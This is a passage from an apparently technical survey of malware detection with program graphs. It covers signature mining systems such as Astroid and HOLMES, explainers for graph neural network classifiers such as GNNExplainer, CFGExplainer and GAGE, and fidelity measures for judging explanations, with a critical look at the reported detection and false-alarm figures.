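$$w_y = \frac{\text{number of benign apps} + 1}{\text{number of benign apps with } y + 1}$$

If 99 of 9,999 benign apps have a property, its weight is 10,000 / 100 = 100. A property that half of them have gets a weight of about 2. Astroid considers the type of property as well as its rarity. It ranks the events that can trigger a component above suspicious function calls, and function calls above data flows. It compares two candidates on data flows only if they tie on the rest.

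Astroid searches for a signature with a maximum satisfiability solver, which takes some logical conditions that must hold and others that add to a score if they hold. The signature must fit inside every sample, and each suspicious property adds its weight to the score. The solver returns the best possible signature, whereas LEAP may miss it. This search is feasible because an app has far fewer components than functions. Astroid took less than two seconds per family on average.

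The signature for GoldDream, a family hidden in games and picture viewers, has only two components, a receiver and a service. The system wakes the receiver when the phone starts, a text message arrives, a phone call begins or the state of the phone changes. The receiver then starts the service, which can send text messages and passes the phone's identity number, the subscriber and SIM numbers, and file contents to the internet. Feng and colleagues compared this signature with the output of Drebin, a classifier that lists its most influential features. Drebin's top feature for GoldDream was a function call that sends text messages. About 93% of GoldDream samples make this call, but so do 6.6% of benign apps, and the list doesn't connect it to a trigger or to the stolen data.

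On 1,025 samples from 13 families, signatures that Astroid built from five samples each identified the right family 93.8% of the time, compared with 90% for signatures that experts had spent weeks writing by hand. With two samples per signature, Astroid still reached 90.8%. Drebin, trained on five samples of the target family plus all the other families, detected 70.7% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

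Astroid flagged eight of 10,495 apps from Google Play. Most antivirus scanners also classified all eight as malicious, so the team counted no false alarms.

That result depends on exact matching, which found only 61% of the samples after the team disguised them, including by changing how their components connect. Approximate matching, which accepts a program that shares enough of the signature, found 94.3% and wrongly flagged at most four of the Google Play apps. A looser setting, meant to catch unknown families, flagged 395. Antivirus scanners did not flag 306 of these. The team inspected 40 of the 306 by hand, judged 22 malicious, and from this estimated a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. That rate would produce about 13,000 false alarms in a store with a million apps.

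### Frequent, unusual and malicious behaviour

These methods assume that behaviour common in malware and rare in benign programs is likely to be malicious. Palahan, Babić and colleagues, in *Extraction of Statistically Significant Malware Behaviors* (2013), objected that exact patterns only recognise behaviour from the training data and come without a measure of confidence. Their method combines mining with explanation, because it uses a classifier to find subgraphs. They trained a linear classifier on how often one system call passes its result to another, for every pair of calls. The classifier gave each type of edge a weight, positive if the edge indicated malware and negative if it indicated a benign program.

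In a new program's graph, the method looks for a part where edges with high weights cluster together. The search always finds something, so the team tested whether the cluster was stronger than chance would produce. In one version of the test, they shuffled the weights among the graph's edges, repeated the search on each shuffled copy, and counted how often it found an equally strong cluster. If 3 of 1,000 copies have one, the p-value is 0.003. Repeating the search makes the comparison fair, because the original cluster was also picked by a search.

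The team collected 2,393 malware programs from 50 families and 50 benign programs, and ran the benign programs several times to get 434 graphs. To check the significant subgraphs, they translated the antivirus company McAfee's descriptions of each family into lists of system calls, marked the matching parts of the graphs and compared these parts with the subgraphs. The average F1 score, which combines the share of found edges that were correct with the share of correct edges found, ranged from 0.28 for Hupigon to 0.45 for Banbra and Stration. The overlap is modest, but the rough translation would have lowered the score of even a perfect method.

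Hupigon is a backdoor, which does little until an attacker sends it commands. Of its 30 samples, 28 showed no significant subgraph, and in 24 of those the only extracted behaviour was a check for another running copy.

Palahan and colleagues also replaced their own search with gSpan. The significant subgraphs gSpan found came from only three families, with F1 scores between 0.13 and 0.30, and its subgraphs from malware looked no more unusual than those from benign programs. Their own test also flagged two benign programs, the Chrome browser and the installer of a fan-control program, which both had a p-value of 0 when the weights were shuffled. Comparing these two with other benign programs removed the false positives.

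Patterns can also be chosen by how well they compress the graphs, instead of how often they occur. In *Leveraging Compression-based Graph Mining for Behavior-based Malware Detection*, Wüchner, Cisłak and colleagues built graphs whose nodes are processes, files, registry entries and network connections, and whose edges record how many bytes moved between them. In an early trial, the frequency-based miner gSpan returned almost only simple patterns, such as reading certain system libraries. Malware can easily avoid these patterns, and they can miss more complex behaviour such as a program copying itself.

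Their method ranks patterns by how much smaller the graphs become when each occurrence is replaced by a single node. Suppose 90 of 100 malware graphs contain a pattern with one edge, and 60 contain a pattern with six. Replacing the first pattern removes 90 edges and replacing the second removes 360, so the second ranks higher even though it is less frequent. Another version of the method scores a pattern by the share of each graph's bytes that the removed edges carried, adding up these shares over the malware graphs and subtracting those for the benign graphs.

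The team expected many false alarms if a single matching pattern were enough to condemn a program, so they trained a classifier on the matches. In tests on 6,994 malware graphs and 513 benign ones, they allowed false alarms on 0.5% of the benign graphs:

| Mining method | Malware detected | AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSpan | 15.9% | 0.953 | 13 seconds |
| Compression, by structure | 75.4% | 0.943 | 57 minutes |
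| Compression, by bytes | 96.7% | 0.993 | 2 minutes |

Although 15.9% and 96.7% are far apart, the AUC, which covers all possible false-alarm rates, differs by only 0.04. Half a percent of 513 graphs is fewer than three, so a few benign programs that resemble malware can determine the figures in the first column. The classifiers also differ in their input as well as their patterns, because the best one received the share of bytes that each pattern covers, while the gSpan one received counts of matches. The experiment is good evidence against choosing patterns by frequency alone, but Wüchner and colleagues did not test compression against LEAP or CORK, which, unlike gSpan, use the class labels.

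### What the detection rates measure

| Study | Malware | Benign | Malware detected | False alarms | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christodorescu and colleagues | 16 worms | 6 programs | 4 later versions of Netsky | Not reported | One pattern |
| Fredrikson and colleagues | 420 samples | 49 programs | 86.56% | 0 | Combinations of patterns |
| Palahan and colleagues | 2,393 samples | 50 programs | 86.77% | 0 | Linear classifier |
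| Feng and colleagues | 1,025 samples | 10,495 apps | 93.8% | 0 | One pattern per family |
| Wüchner and colleagues | 6,994 graphs | 513 graphs | 96.7% | 0.5% | Classifier trained on patterns |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because Astroid had to name the right family, not just detect malware, and in two of the other studies a classifier made the decision. The 86.77% reported by Palahan and colleagues therefore does not show whether their subgraphs could detect malware. Their test was stricter than that of HOLMES in one respect, because no family appeared in both the training and the test data.

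The reports of zero false alarms are also not equally strong evidence. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of all benign programs would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 49. The HOLMES zero may rest on only 28 programs, since the false-alarm rates at its stricter settings (10.7%, 28.5% and 57.14%) match 3, 8 and 16 programs out of 28. The team also used 28 benign programs to steer the search for combinations. If they counted false alarms on those same programs, the zero is partly a result of that steering. Palahan and colleagues noted that they could not tell whether HOLMES had kept its training and test programs apart. Their own zero comes from about ten benign programs in each of five test rounds, and they took most of their list of programs from the HOLMES study.

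Astroid's exact matching raised no false alarms among 10,495 apps, so the same reasoning puts its false-alarm rate below about 0.03%, at least for apps like those on Google Play in 2013 and 2014. Those apps and the Windows programs in the 2007, 2010 and 2013 studies are now more than a decade old. Software has changed a great deal since then, and behaviour that was rare among benign programs may now be common.

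### What later work kept

Bertrand Van Ouytsel and Legay, in *Malware Analysis with Symbolic Execution and Graph Kernel*, kept the system call dependency graph but found a way of using it that worked better than signatures. They built the graphs by symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths by using placeholders for its inputs. They had 1,874 malware samples from 15 families. For each family, gSpan extracted the largest subgraphs common to a set of training samples as the signature, and a new sample was assigned to the family with the closest signature. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.693.

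Much of the confusion came from overlapping signatures. Those for RemcosRAT and Ircbot were identical by the team's measure, and Delf's was close to both. gSpan had searched only for subgraphs that a family's members share, without checking whether they set the family apart from others. The focus on the largest subgraphs also left out small, isolated calls, such as a check for whether an analyst is watching the program.

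The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which measures how similar two whole graphs are, did much better, with an F1 score of 0.929. Each node's first label is the name of its system call. The kernel then repeatedly gives each node a new label that combines its own label with those of its neighbours. Two graphs are similar if they share many labels, so a lone system call still counts. A standard classifier uses these similarities to assign each graph to a malware family. But the kernel produces no signature for an analyst to read.

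Mined patterns also remain in use as inputs to classifiers. The patterns are still readable, but the classification depends on how a trained model weighs the matches, which can number in the thousands.

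## How is the part of a graph that a trained classifier relies on found?

To show why a trained classifier put a program in a particular family, an explainer has to find the part of the program's graph that accounts for the classifier's answer. Mined patterns do not show this.

As in mining, there are too many subgraphs to try them all. The control flow graphs in *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques* (Mohammadian, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) have about 94,000 blocks and 55,000 edges on average (many blocks stand alone), and a graph with 55,000 edges has 2<sup>55,000</sup> sets of edges. Every explainer therefore needs a shortcut, and these differ in speed and in what they can miss.

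An invented program helps to compare them. Its three parts are start-up code, a loop that decodes hidden text, and code that sends data over the network. The table gives the probability that a trained classifier assigns to one malware family when it receives only some of these parts.

| Parts kept | Probability of the family |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Sending code | 0.20 |
| Decoding loop | 0.30 |
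| Decoding loop and sending code | 0.90 |
| Everything | 0.90 |

The start-up code makes no difference in any combination. The right explanation is the loop together with the sending code, because neither has much effect alone.

### Gradients

Gradient methods start by giving every edge in the graph a weight of 1. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the classifier's output would change if that edge's weight changed slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all edges at once.

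Gradients work badly when the output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose a program contains two copies of the decoding loop, and either copy alone would bring the probability to 0.98. Slightly weakening one copy barely changes the probability, because the other is still there. Both loops therefore get gradients near zero, although the probability would collapse if both were removed. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) adds that the problem is worse for graphs. An edge either exists or doesn't, while a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in its weight, and that gradient may be very large within a narrow range of weights and small everywhere else.

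Integrated Gradients reduces the problem by raising the input gradually from a blank starting point to its real value and averaging the gradients along the way. In the example with two loops, the gradients are large early on, while the evidence is still building up, so both loops get credit. Guided Backpropagation, another common variant, discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

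### GNNExplainer: fitting a mask to one graph

Ying and colleagues looked instead for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. They defined the best subgraph $G_S$ as the one with the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$, that is, the one that most reduces uncertainty about it:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the network assigns one class a probability of 1 and highest when it assigns all classes equal probability. The network is already trained, so $H(Y)$ is fixed, and the task is to find a subgraph that makes the network's prediction as certain as possible.

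GNNExplainer avoids trying every subgraph by allowing edges to be partly present. It proceeds as follows:

1. Give each edge a weight between 0 and 1. Together these weights form the mask.
2. Run the trained network on the masked graph, with each edge's messages scaled by its weight.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the probability of the predicted class. One penalty keeps the total weight small, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.
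4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then drop the edges with low weights.

Without the penalties, the quantity that GNNExplainer minimises is

$$-\log P(Y = y \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M))$$

$A$ is the table of edges, $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge, $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. For the invented program, the size penalty drives the weights in the start-up code to zero, since this does not lower the probability. It cannot do the same to the weights in the loop or the sending code without lowering the probability a lot.

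Unlike the original definition, this formula targets a particular class $y$, because entropy is also low when a subgraph makes the network certain of the wrong class. Ying and colleagues let GNNExplainer users set $y$ to the predicted class or the true one, much like the choice between model and phenomenon in GraphFramEx. The two settings give the same result unless the network's prediction is wrong.

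GNNExplainer runs the network once on a graph whose edges are partly present, according to their weights in the mask. This approximates the ideal procedure, which would draw many subgraphs at random, using the weights as probabilities, and average the network's uncertainty over them. The approximation is mathematically justified only if the uncertainty is a convex function of the weights. Ying and colleagues acknowledged that this does not hold for neural networks and relied on experiments showing that the results were usually good.

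GNNExplainer can also mask node features, such as a block's instruction counts. It replaces a masked feature with values drawn from the data rather than with zero, because zero is itself information, for example that a block makes no function calls.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that masks and gradients are more alike than the criticism of gradients suggests. The proof covers a simple case in which the network's raw score for a class is a sum of separate contributions, one per neighbour. In that case, the best subgraph under GNNExplainer's objective contains exactly the edges whose gradient times input is positive. If three edges contribute 3, 0.1 and −2, it contains the first two, and only the size penalty would remove the second. The result does not extend to combined effects such as the one between the loop and the sending code.

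GNNExplainer has to fit a new mask for every program, and nothing it finds in one member of a family helps with the next.

### PGExplainer: predicting the mask

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains a single small network to predict masks for any graph. The network uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the classifier has computed for the nodes. For an edge from node $i$ to node $j$, it takes the two nodes' embeddings, joined into one list, and returns a number $\omega_{ij}$. The larger $\omega_{ij}$ is, the more likely the edge is to belong in the explanation, and $\omega_{ij} = 2$ means an 88% chance.

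During training, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs according to these probabilities. A strict yes or no for each edge would leave the training algorithm without a gradient to follow, so PGExplainer gives the edge a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the edge's weight comes to 0 or 1. If $\omega = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the top of the fraction is −2.2 + 2 = −0.2, which gives a weight of 0.45 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1. Most draws of $\epsilon$ give a weight above 0.5. For example, $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1.

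PGExplainer runs the classifier on each sampled graph and compares its output with the output for the whole graph. Training adjusts the small network over many samples and graphs to bring the two outputs closer together. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes another loss term that keeps the subgraph small. After training, PGExplainer can score the edges of a new program without further fitting.

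In the 2020 tests, PGExplainer's AUC on graph classification was up to 24.7% higher than the leading earlier method's. Sharing one network across graphs is a drawback for malware, because PGExplainer works less well the less a new program resembles the ones used in training. Both PGExplainer and GNNExplainer treat the edges as independent choices, so for the program with two copies of the decoding loop, neither can represent the option of keeping just one copy, whichever it is.

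### SubgraphX: searching for a connected effect

Scoring edges separately works poorly when the effect comes from a combination of edges. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs instead. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a gain fairly among cooperating players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds across every order in which the players could join.

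For the invented program, the gain is 0.80, the rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.90. If the decoding loop joins before the sending code, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, adding 0.20. If it joins afterwards, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90, adding 0.70. The two cases are equally common, so the loop's Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The sending code gets 0.35 and the start-up code 0, and the three values add up to the full gain.

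SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player in a cooperative game and the nodes around it as the others. The loop and the sending code together have a value of 0.80 as a single player, so they rank above either part alone. The whole graph also has a value of 0.80, which is why the search needs a limit on subgraph size.

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search to find good candidates. The root of the tree is the whole graph, and each branch removes a node. The search repeatedly goes down the tree, favoring branches that have led to high scores but also trying some that it has rarely visited.

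Computing exact Shapley values is impractical because each added player doubles the number of combinations. SubgraphX approximates them and considers only the nodes that can affect the candidate subgraph. In a network with three rounds of message passing, nodes more than three edges away cannot change the embeddings inside the subgraph. The classifier still has to process many altered graphs for each program.

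### CFGExplainer: ranking the blocks of a malware graph

The methods above came out of general research on graphs. In *CFGExplainer*, Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues (2022) built what they described as the first explainer for malware classifiers that take control flow graphs as input. They reasoned that an analyst wants to know which code to read, so CFGExplainer ranks blocks of code, whereas GNNExplainer and PGExplainer rank edges.

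CFGExplainer first trains two small networks together:

1. The malware classifier turns each block into an embedding of 128 numbers and predicts a family for the whole program.
2. The scoring network reads each block's embedding and returns a score between 0 and 1.
3. CFGExplainer multiplies each embedding by its score. An embedding that starts (4, 2) becomes (3.6, 1.8) with a score of 0.9, and (0.4, 0.2) with a score of 0.1.
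4. A second network, the surrogate classifier, reads the scaled embeddings and predicts a family.
5. Training adjusts both networks so that the surrogate's prediction agrees with the malware classifier's.

The loss over a batch of $m$ graphs is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log Y[C_i]$$

where $C_i$ is the family that the malware classifier chose for graph $i$, and $Y[C_i]$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to this family. If the scoring network gives a low score to a block that the surrogate needs, the surrogate does worse and the loss rises. The scoring network can therefore learn which blocks matter without anyone having to label them by hand. The target is the malware classifier's own answer, right or wrong.

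The surrogate is necessary because the malware classifier's weights must stay fixed. If training changed them, the embeddings would change too, and the scores would explain a different classifier. The scores therefore reflect what helps the surrogate copy the classifier, which may differ from what the classifier uses.

Nothing in the loss penalises high scores, so a score of 0.8 means little by itself, and CFGExplainer uses the scores to rank the blocks. For a graph with 1,000 blocks and a step size of 10%, CFGExplainer scores all the blocks and cuts every edge into and out of the 100 lowest. The malware classifier then recomputes the embeddings, and CFGExplainer scores the remaining 900 blocks, cuts off the lowest 100, and repeats the process until it has ranked every block. The recomputation matters because message passing mixes information from neighbouring blocks, so a block that scored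 well only because of a neighbour can lose its high score once that neighbour is cut off.

The output is a ranking of the blocks and a series of nested subgraphs, from the top 10% of blocks up to the whole graph. These subgraphs may consist of several unconnected pieces. The published algorithm removes a block's edges but keeps its features, so the influence of a removed block depends on how the classifier treats isolated nodes.

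### The 2022 comparison

Herath and colleagues tested the four explainers on 1,056 graphs of up to 7,352 blocks, divided equally among 11 malware families and a class of harmless programs. The family labels came from a majority vote of five antivirus scanners. The malware classifier, a graph neural network with three rounds of message passing, was 98% accurate on whole graphs. The team kept only the part of each graph that an explainer ranked highest and measured how often the classifier still gave the right family.

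| Explainer | Accuracy with top 10% of blocks | Accuracy with top 20% of blocks | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52% | 71% | 3.9 minutes |
| PGExplainer | 19% | 34% | 6.4 minutes |
| SubgraphX | 16% | 20% | 127.8 minutes |
| GNNExplainer | 11% | 17% | 42.8 minutes |

GNNExplainer's smallest subgraphs were barely more useful than random guessing, which would be right 8% of the time among 12 classes. CFGExplainer's results varied a lot between families. With 20% of the blocks, the classifier recognised 96% of Swizzor samples but only 45% of Sdbot samples.

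CFGExplainer and PGExplainer also needed more than two hours of training before their first explanation. Even including training, CFGExplainer had taken less time than GNNExplainer by the fourth program. At these speeds, explaining all 1,056 graphs would take CFGExplainer about three days and SubgraphX about three months. Herath and colleagues attributed PGExplainer's slower pace to the fact that it processes pairs of blocks, of which there could be up to 54 million in the largest graph, while CFGExplainer processes blocks one at a time.

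The test measured sufficiency, which is whether the kept blocks alone are enough for the classifier. The result was partial, since accuracy fell by 27 percentage points when the classifier had only 20% of the blocks. The test did not measure necessity, which is whether the classifier's answer changes when the kept blocks are removed. In a program with two copies of a decoding loop, for example, one copy could be sufficient without being necessary. Herath and colleagues left a fuller set of quality measures to future work.

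The team also did not test randomly picked blocks for comparison, which would have shown how much of the 71% came from good ranking. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer may also have been at a disadvantage, because they rank edges and the test counted blocks. The team used one collection and one classifier, and noted that another classifier might rely on different blocks to reach the same answer.

GNNExplainer did much better in a test by Mohammadian and colleagues, who kept the top 10% of edges and used a classifier only to detect whether a program was malicious. Accuracy was at least 92% on function call graphs but as low as 75% on control flow graphs. About 82% of the samples were malware, so always answering "malware" would have been right that often. By that standard, the explanations on function call graphs kept some useful information, but the worst ones on control flow graphs made the classifier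 less accurate than if it had ignored the graph and always answered "malware".

In one of these settings, accuracy fell when the team kept 20% of the edges instead of 10%. In the 2022 comparison, accuracy on SubgraphX's subgraphs for the Vundo family also fell, from 67% with 10% of the blocks to 17% with 20%. A graph with most of its edges missing may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the classifier's output hard to predict.

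### GAGE: evolving a subgraph

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer need gradients from inside the classifier. Saqib, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *GAGE*, used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output. It imitates natural selection:

1. Create a population of candidate subgraphs, each written as a list of edges.
2. Run the classifier on each candidate and compare its output with the output for the whole graph.
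3. Keep the candidates whose outputs are closest.
4. Combine pairs of these into new candidates, and change a few edges at random.
5. Repeat for a set number of generations.

The measure of closeness is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of class probabilities:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (P_i - C_i)^2}$$

$P_i$ is the probability of class $i$ for the whole graph, and $C_i$ is its probability for the candidate. Suppose the classifier gives a program probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for three families. One candidate subgraph yields 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and another yields 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The distances are 0.12 and 0.19, so GAGE selects the first. GAGE therefore requires an explanation to reproduce all the classifier's probabilities, not only the highest. GNNExplainer's formula would select the second candidate, because it maximises the probability of the predicted family. PGExplainer's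 loss also compares the full list of probabilities and would be lower for the first.

The whole graph always has a distance of zero, so the length of the edge list has to limit the size of the explanation. Like any random search, a genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best subgraph.

Saqib and colleagues tested GAGE on 612 harmless files and 1,799 malicious ones from six families. Their graphs used descriptions from a language model trained on assembly code, which are richer than the instruction counts in CFGExplainer. The edges also distinguished four kinds of connection, such as branches within a function and links between functions. They reported 87% accuracy for GAGE and 83% for CFGExplainer. These figures measure how well each complete system classifies programs. Much of the gap could come from the graph descriptions and the classifier, so the gap is weak evidence about which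 explainer finds better subgraphs.

Saqib and colleagues also compared the subgraphs of different families, using features such as edge counts and average connections per block. The average difference between two families was 0.93 for GAGE and 0.62 for CFGExplainer. They called this a robustness score and reported it as a percentage, although some pairs of families score almost 2. A high score means that the subgraphs of two families look different, which could be for reasons unrelated to the classifier's decision. Each comparison also used at most five subgraphs per family.

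Nobody had marked the important code in the malware files, so the GAGE team also used MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations. In the molecules that do, GAGE highlighted chlorine and hydrogen atoms. Luo and colleagues had used the same collection to illustrate PGExplainer, which highlighted a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. Both results could be correct, because the teams explained different classifiers, and two classifiers may rely on different features of the same data. For the same reason, a highlighted subgraph that matches what chemists know is a good sign but does not prove that the explainer found what the classifier used.

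### FCGAT: attention inside the classifier

All of these methods explain a classifier after training, but *FCGAT* (Someya, Otsubo and Otsuka, 2023) builds the explanation into the classifier itself. FCGAT reads a function call graph, so its explanations consist of functions, which are easier for an analyst to read than single blocks. It reverses the graph's arrows so that information flows from a called function to its caller. For example, a function that downloads files receives the features of the system functions it calls.

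FCGAT then combines all the functions into one summary of the program, using an attention mechanism that gives each function a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot q}}, \qquad r = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the embedding of function $i$, and $q$ is a query, a list of numbers that encodes which features currently count most. The product $u_i \cdot q$ is large when the embedding matches the query. If three functions have products of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The summary $r$ is the weighted average of the embeddings. FCGAT does this four times, updating the query each time, and ranks the functions' importance by their weights from the last round.

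Its message-passing step also has attention weights, but Someya and colleagues did not use them as explanations. Each weight measures a function only relative to the other neighbours of the same node, so a node's only neighbour gets a weight of 1 even if it is irrelevant. The final ranking is also incomplete, because the classifier also uses the last query, which depends on the weights from earlier rounds.

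Someya and colleagues tested the ranking on 23,369 programs sorted into eight types of malware, such as trojans, worms and ransomware. FCGAT was 95% accurate on whole graphs and 69.67% accurate with only the top 1% of functions, about six per program. The researchers concluded that about six functions can characterise a piece of malware.

The mix of programs in the collection undermines that conclusion. Trojans account for 15,674 of them, so a classifier that always answered "trojan" would be right 67% of the time. The six functions raise accuracy less than three points above that. Accuracy then stayed between 68% and 73% until the subgraphs contained half of all functions, as would be expected if the classifier answered "trojan" for most of the reduced graphs. The team also tested the ranking on the programs used to train the classifier, and did not report accuracy separately for each type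 of malware.

FCGAT's 72% accuracy with the top 10% of functions has been compared with CFGExplainer's 52% with the top 10% of blocks. CFGExplainer's 52% is 44 points above random guessing, because its 12 classes were equally large. FCGAT's 72% is only about 5 points above the accuracy of always answering "trojan". The two figures also come from different programs and graphs.

Individual rankings can still be useful. In two samples of the GandCrab ransomware, one a program and the other a code library, FCGAT ranked the same two functions highest, and these functions encrypt and decrypt data. In the library, they had 99.99% of the total weight, so the summary depended almost entirely on them. In the program, they had just 4%, and the rest was spread over the other functions.

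### Explaining several networks at once

Combining several classifiers often improves accuracy, but each may rely on a different part of the graph. In *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) trained three graph neural networks of different designs. A fourth network, the meta-learner, took their predictions as input, gave each an attention weight and produced the final classification.

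To explain a decision, they ran a gradient method on each of the three networks and scaled the edge scores so that they added up to 1 for each network. They then combined the scores using the meta-learner's attention weights:

$$\beta_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, \tilde\beta_{i,k}$$

$\tilde\beta_{i,k}$ is edge $k$'s share of the total edge importance in network $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of network $i$. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an edge has shares of 10%, 2% and 0%, its combined share is 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 0% = 5.6%. An edge can rank high because several networks use it or because the network with the largest weight relies on it.

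The collection had 831 programs, and the task was to separate malware from harmless software. The stacked system was 86.14% accurate and the best single network 83.73%. These figures match 143 and 139 correct answers out of 166, a difference of four programs. Given only the highlighted edges, the stacked system repeated its original answer more often than the single networks did with their own explanations. Removing the highlighted edges changed the stacked system's answer about as often as it changed the single networks' answers. The team left a study with human analysts to future work.

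The attention weights only roughly indicate each network's influence. The meta-learner passes the three weighted predictions through several more layers, which can strengthen a prediction with a low weight or greatly weaken one with a high weight.

The same group's mixture-of-experts design avoids this problem. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) uses six "experts" that share node embeddings but summarise them differently. Some take the average, others the maximum or the spread, and half of the six give extra weight to blocks with many connections. A router, another small network, takes all six summaries as input, selects two experts for each program and gives them weights that add up to 1. The final score for each class is the weighted sum of the two experts' scores.

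The router tends to use the same experts repeatedly. In one version, it sent most test programs to a single pair. Adding a load-balancing penalty, which grows as expert use becomes more uneven, spread the programs more evenly and raised accuracy from 91.67% to 93.59%, or from 143 to 146 correct answers on 156 test programs. The best earlier systems in the test reached 89.10%, or 139 correct.

To explain a decision, the team computed edge scores with Integrated Gradients for only the two selected experts, which takes a third of the work of explaining all six, and added the scores up using the router's weights. The weights are clearly justified here because they also combine the experts' scores in the decision itself. At every subgraph size, explanations from the version with two experts and load balancing scored highest on a measure combining sufficiency and necessity, but the comparison included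 only five versions of the team's own model.

The combined scores also leave out how an edge affects the router's choice of experts. The router receives the same graph as the experts, so an edge can affect the decision by sending the program to a different pair of experts, even if neither selected expert gives that edge a high score.

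## How can one tell whether a subgraph explains the decision?

Different explainers can mark different parts of the same program, and usually nobody knows beforehand which part the classifier used. Researchers therefore run the classifier on the marked subgraph alone to test whether it is sufficient for the decision, and on the program without it to test whether it is necessary. They compare both results with the result for the whole program.

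### Scoring a subgraph

The usual measures of necessity and sufficiency, Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, are differences in probability:

$$\text{Fid}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus G_s), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = f(G) - f(G_s)$$

Here $f(G)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted family for the whole graph, $G_s$ is the marked subgraph, and $G \setminus G_s$ is the rest of the graph. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+, because the probability drops when the subgraph is removed, and a Fidelity− near zero, because the probability drops little when only the subgraph is kept.

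Suppose a classifier gives a family a probability of 0.95 for the whole graph, 0.90 for the subgraph alone and 0.40 when the subgraph is missing. The necessity measure is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and the loss under sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. In GraphFramEx, Amara and colleagues combined the two into a characterisation score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Fid}^+ \cdot (1 - \text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^+ + (1 - \text{Fid}^-)} = \frac{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.95}{0.55 + 0.95} \approx 0.70$$

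The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low, so a high score on one test cannot make up for a low score on the other. A user who cares more about one test can give it more weight.

The invented program from the previous section illustrates the scores. Its probabilities were 0.90 for the whole program, 0.30 for the decoding loop alone, 0.20 for the sending code alone and 0.10 with neither part.

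| Marked subgraph | Necessity | Loss under sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sending code | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Decoding loop | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Loop and sending code | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Whole program | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |

The loop scores well on necessity, because the prediction collapses without it, but badly on sufficiency. The last row shows a weakness in the measures, since marking the entire program as the explanation gets the top score but explains nothing.

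Researchers therefore compare explanations of equal size, or report sparsity alongside the scores, but they disagree on what sparsity means. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as the fraction of features that the explainer selects, so a small explanation has low sparsity. Others define it as the fraction left out, so a small explanation has high sparsity. Amara and colleagues preferred to fix the number of edges regardless of graph size, because a person can take in only so many. A 5% explanation of a control flow graph with 55,000 edges still has 2,750 edges.

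A subgraph can get a low score even if the classifier used it. For example, if a graph contains two interchangeable copies of the decoding loop, marking only one of them gives a necessity of 0 and therefore a score of 0.

Many studies count changes in the predicted class instead of changes in probability, which can alter the result a lot. In the example with 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, a classifier with two classes, "malicious" and "harmless", would change its prediction when the subgraph was removed. The subgraph would pass both tests and score 1. A classifier with many families might still rank the same family first at 0.40, and then the necessity and the score would both be 0.

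### The trouble with cut-down graphs

The main objection to these tests is that a cut-down graph is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Training makes a classifier accurate on whole programs, but we can infer little from that about how it will respond to a fragment or to a program with a part removed. If its answer changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the missing part.

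*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses the MUTAG molecules to show why a classifier's response to a subgraph alone can be a poor guide to what it does with the whole graph. The chemical group usually held responsible for mutations has just two edges, and no whole molecule in the collection looks like that.

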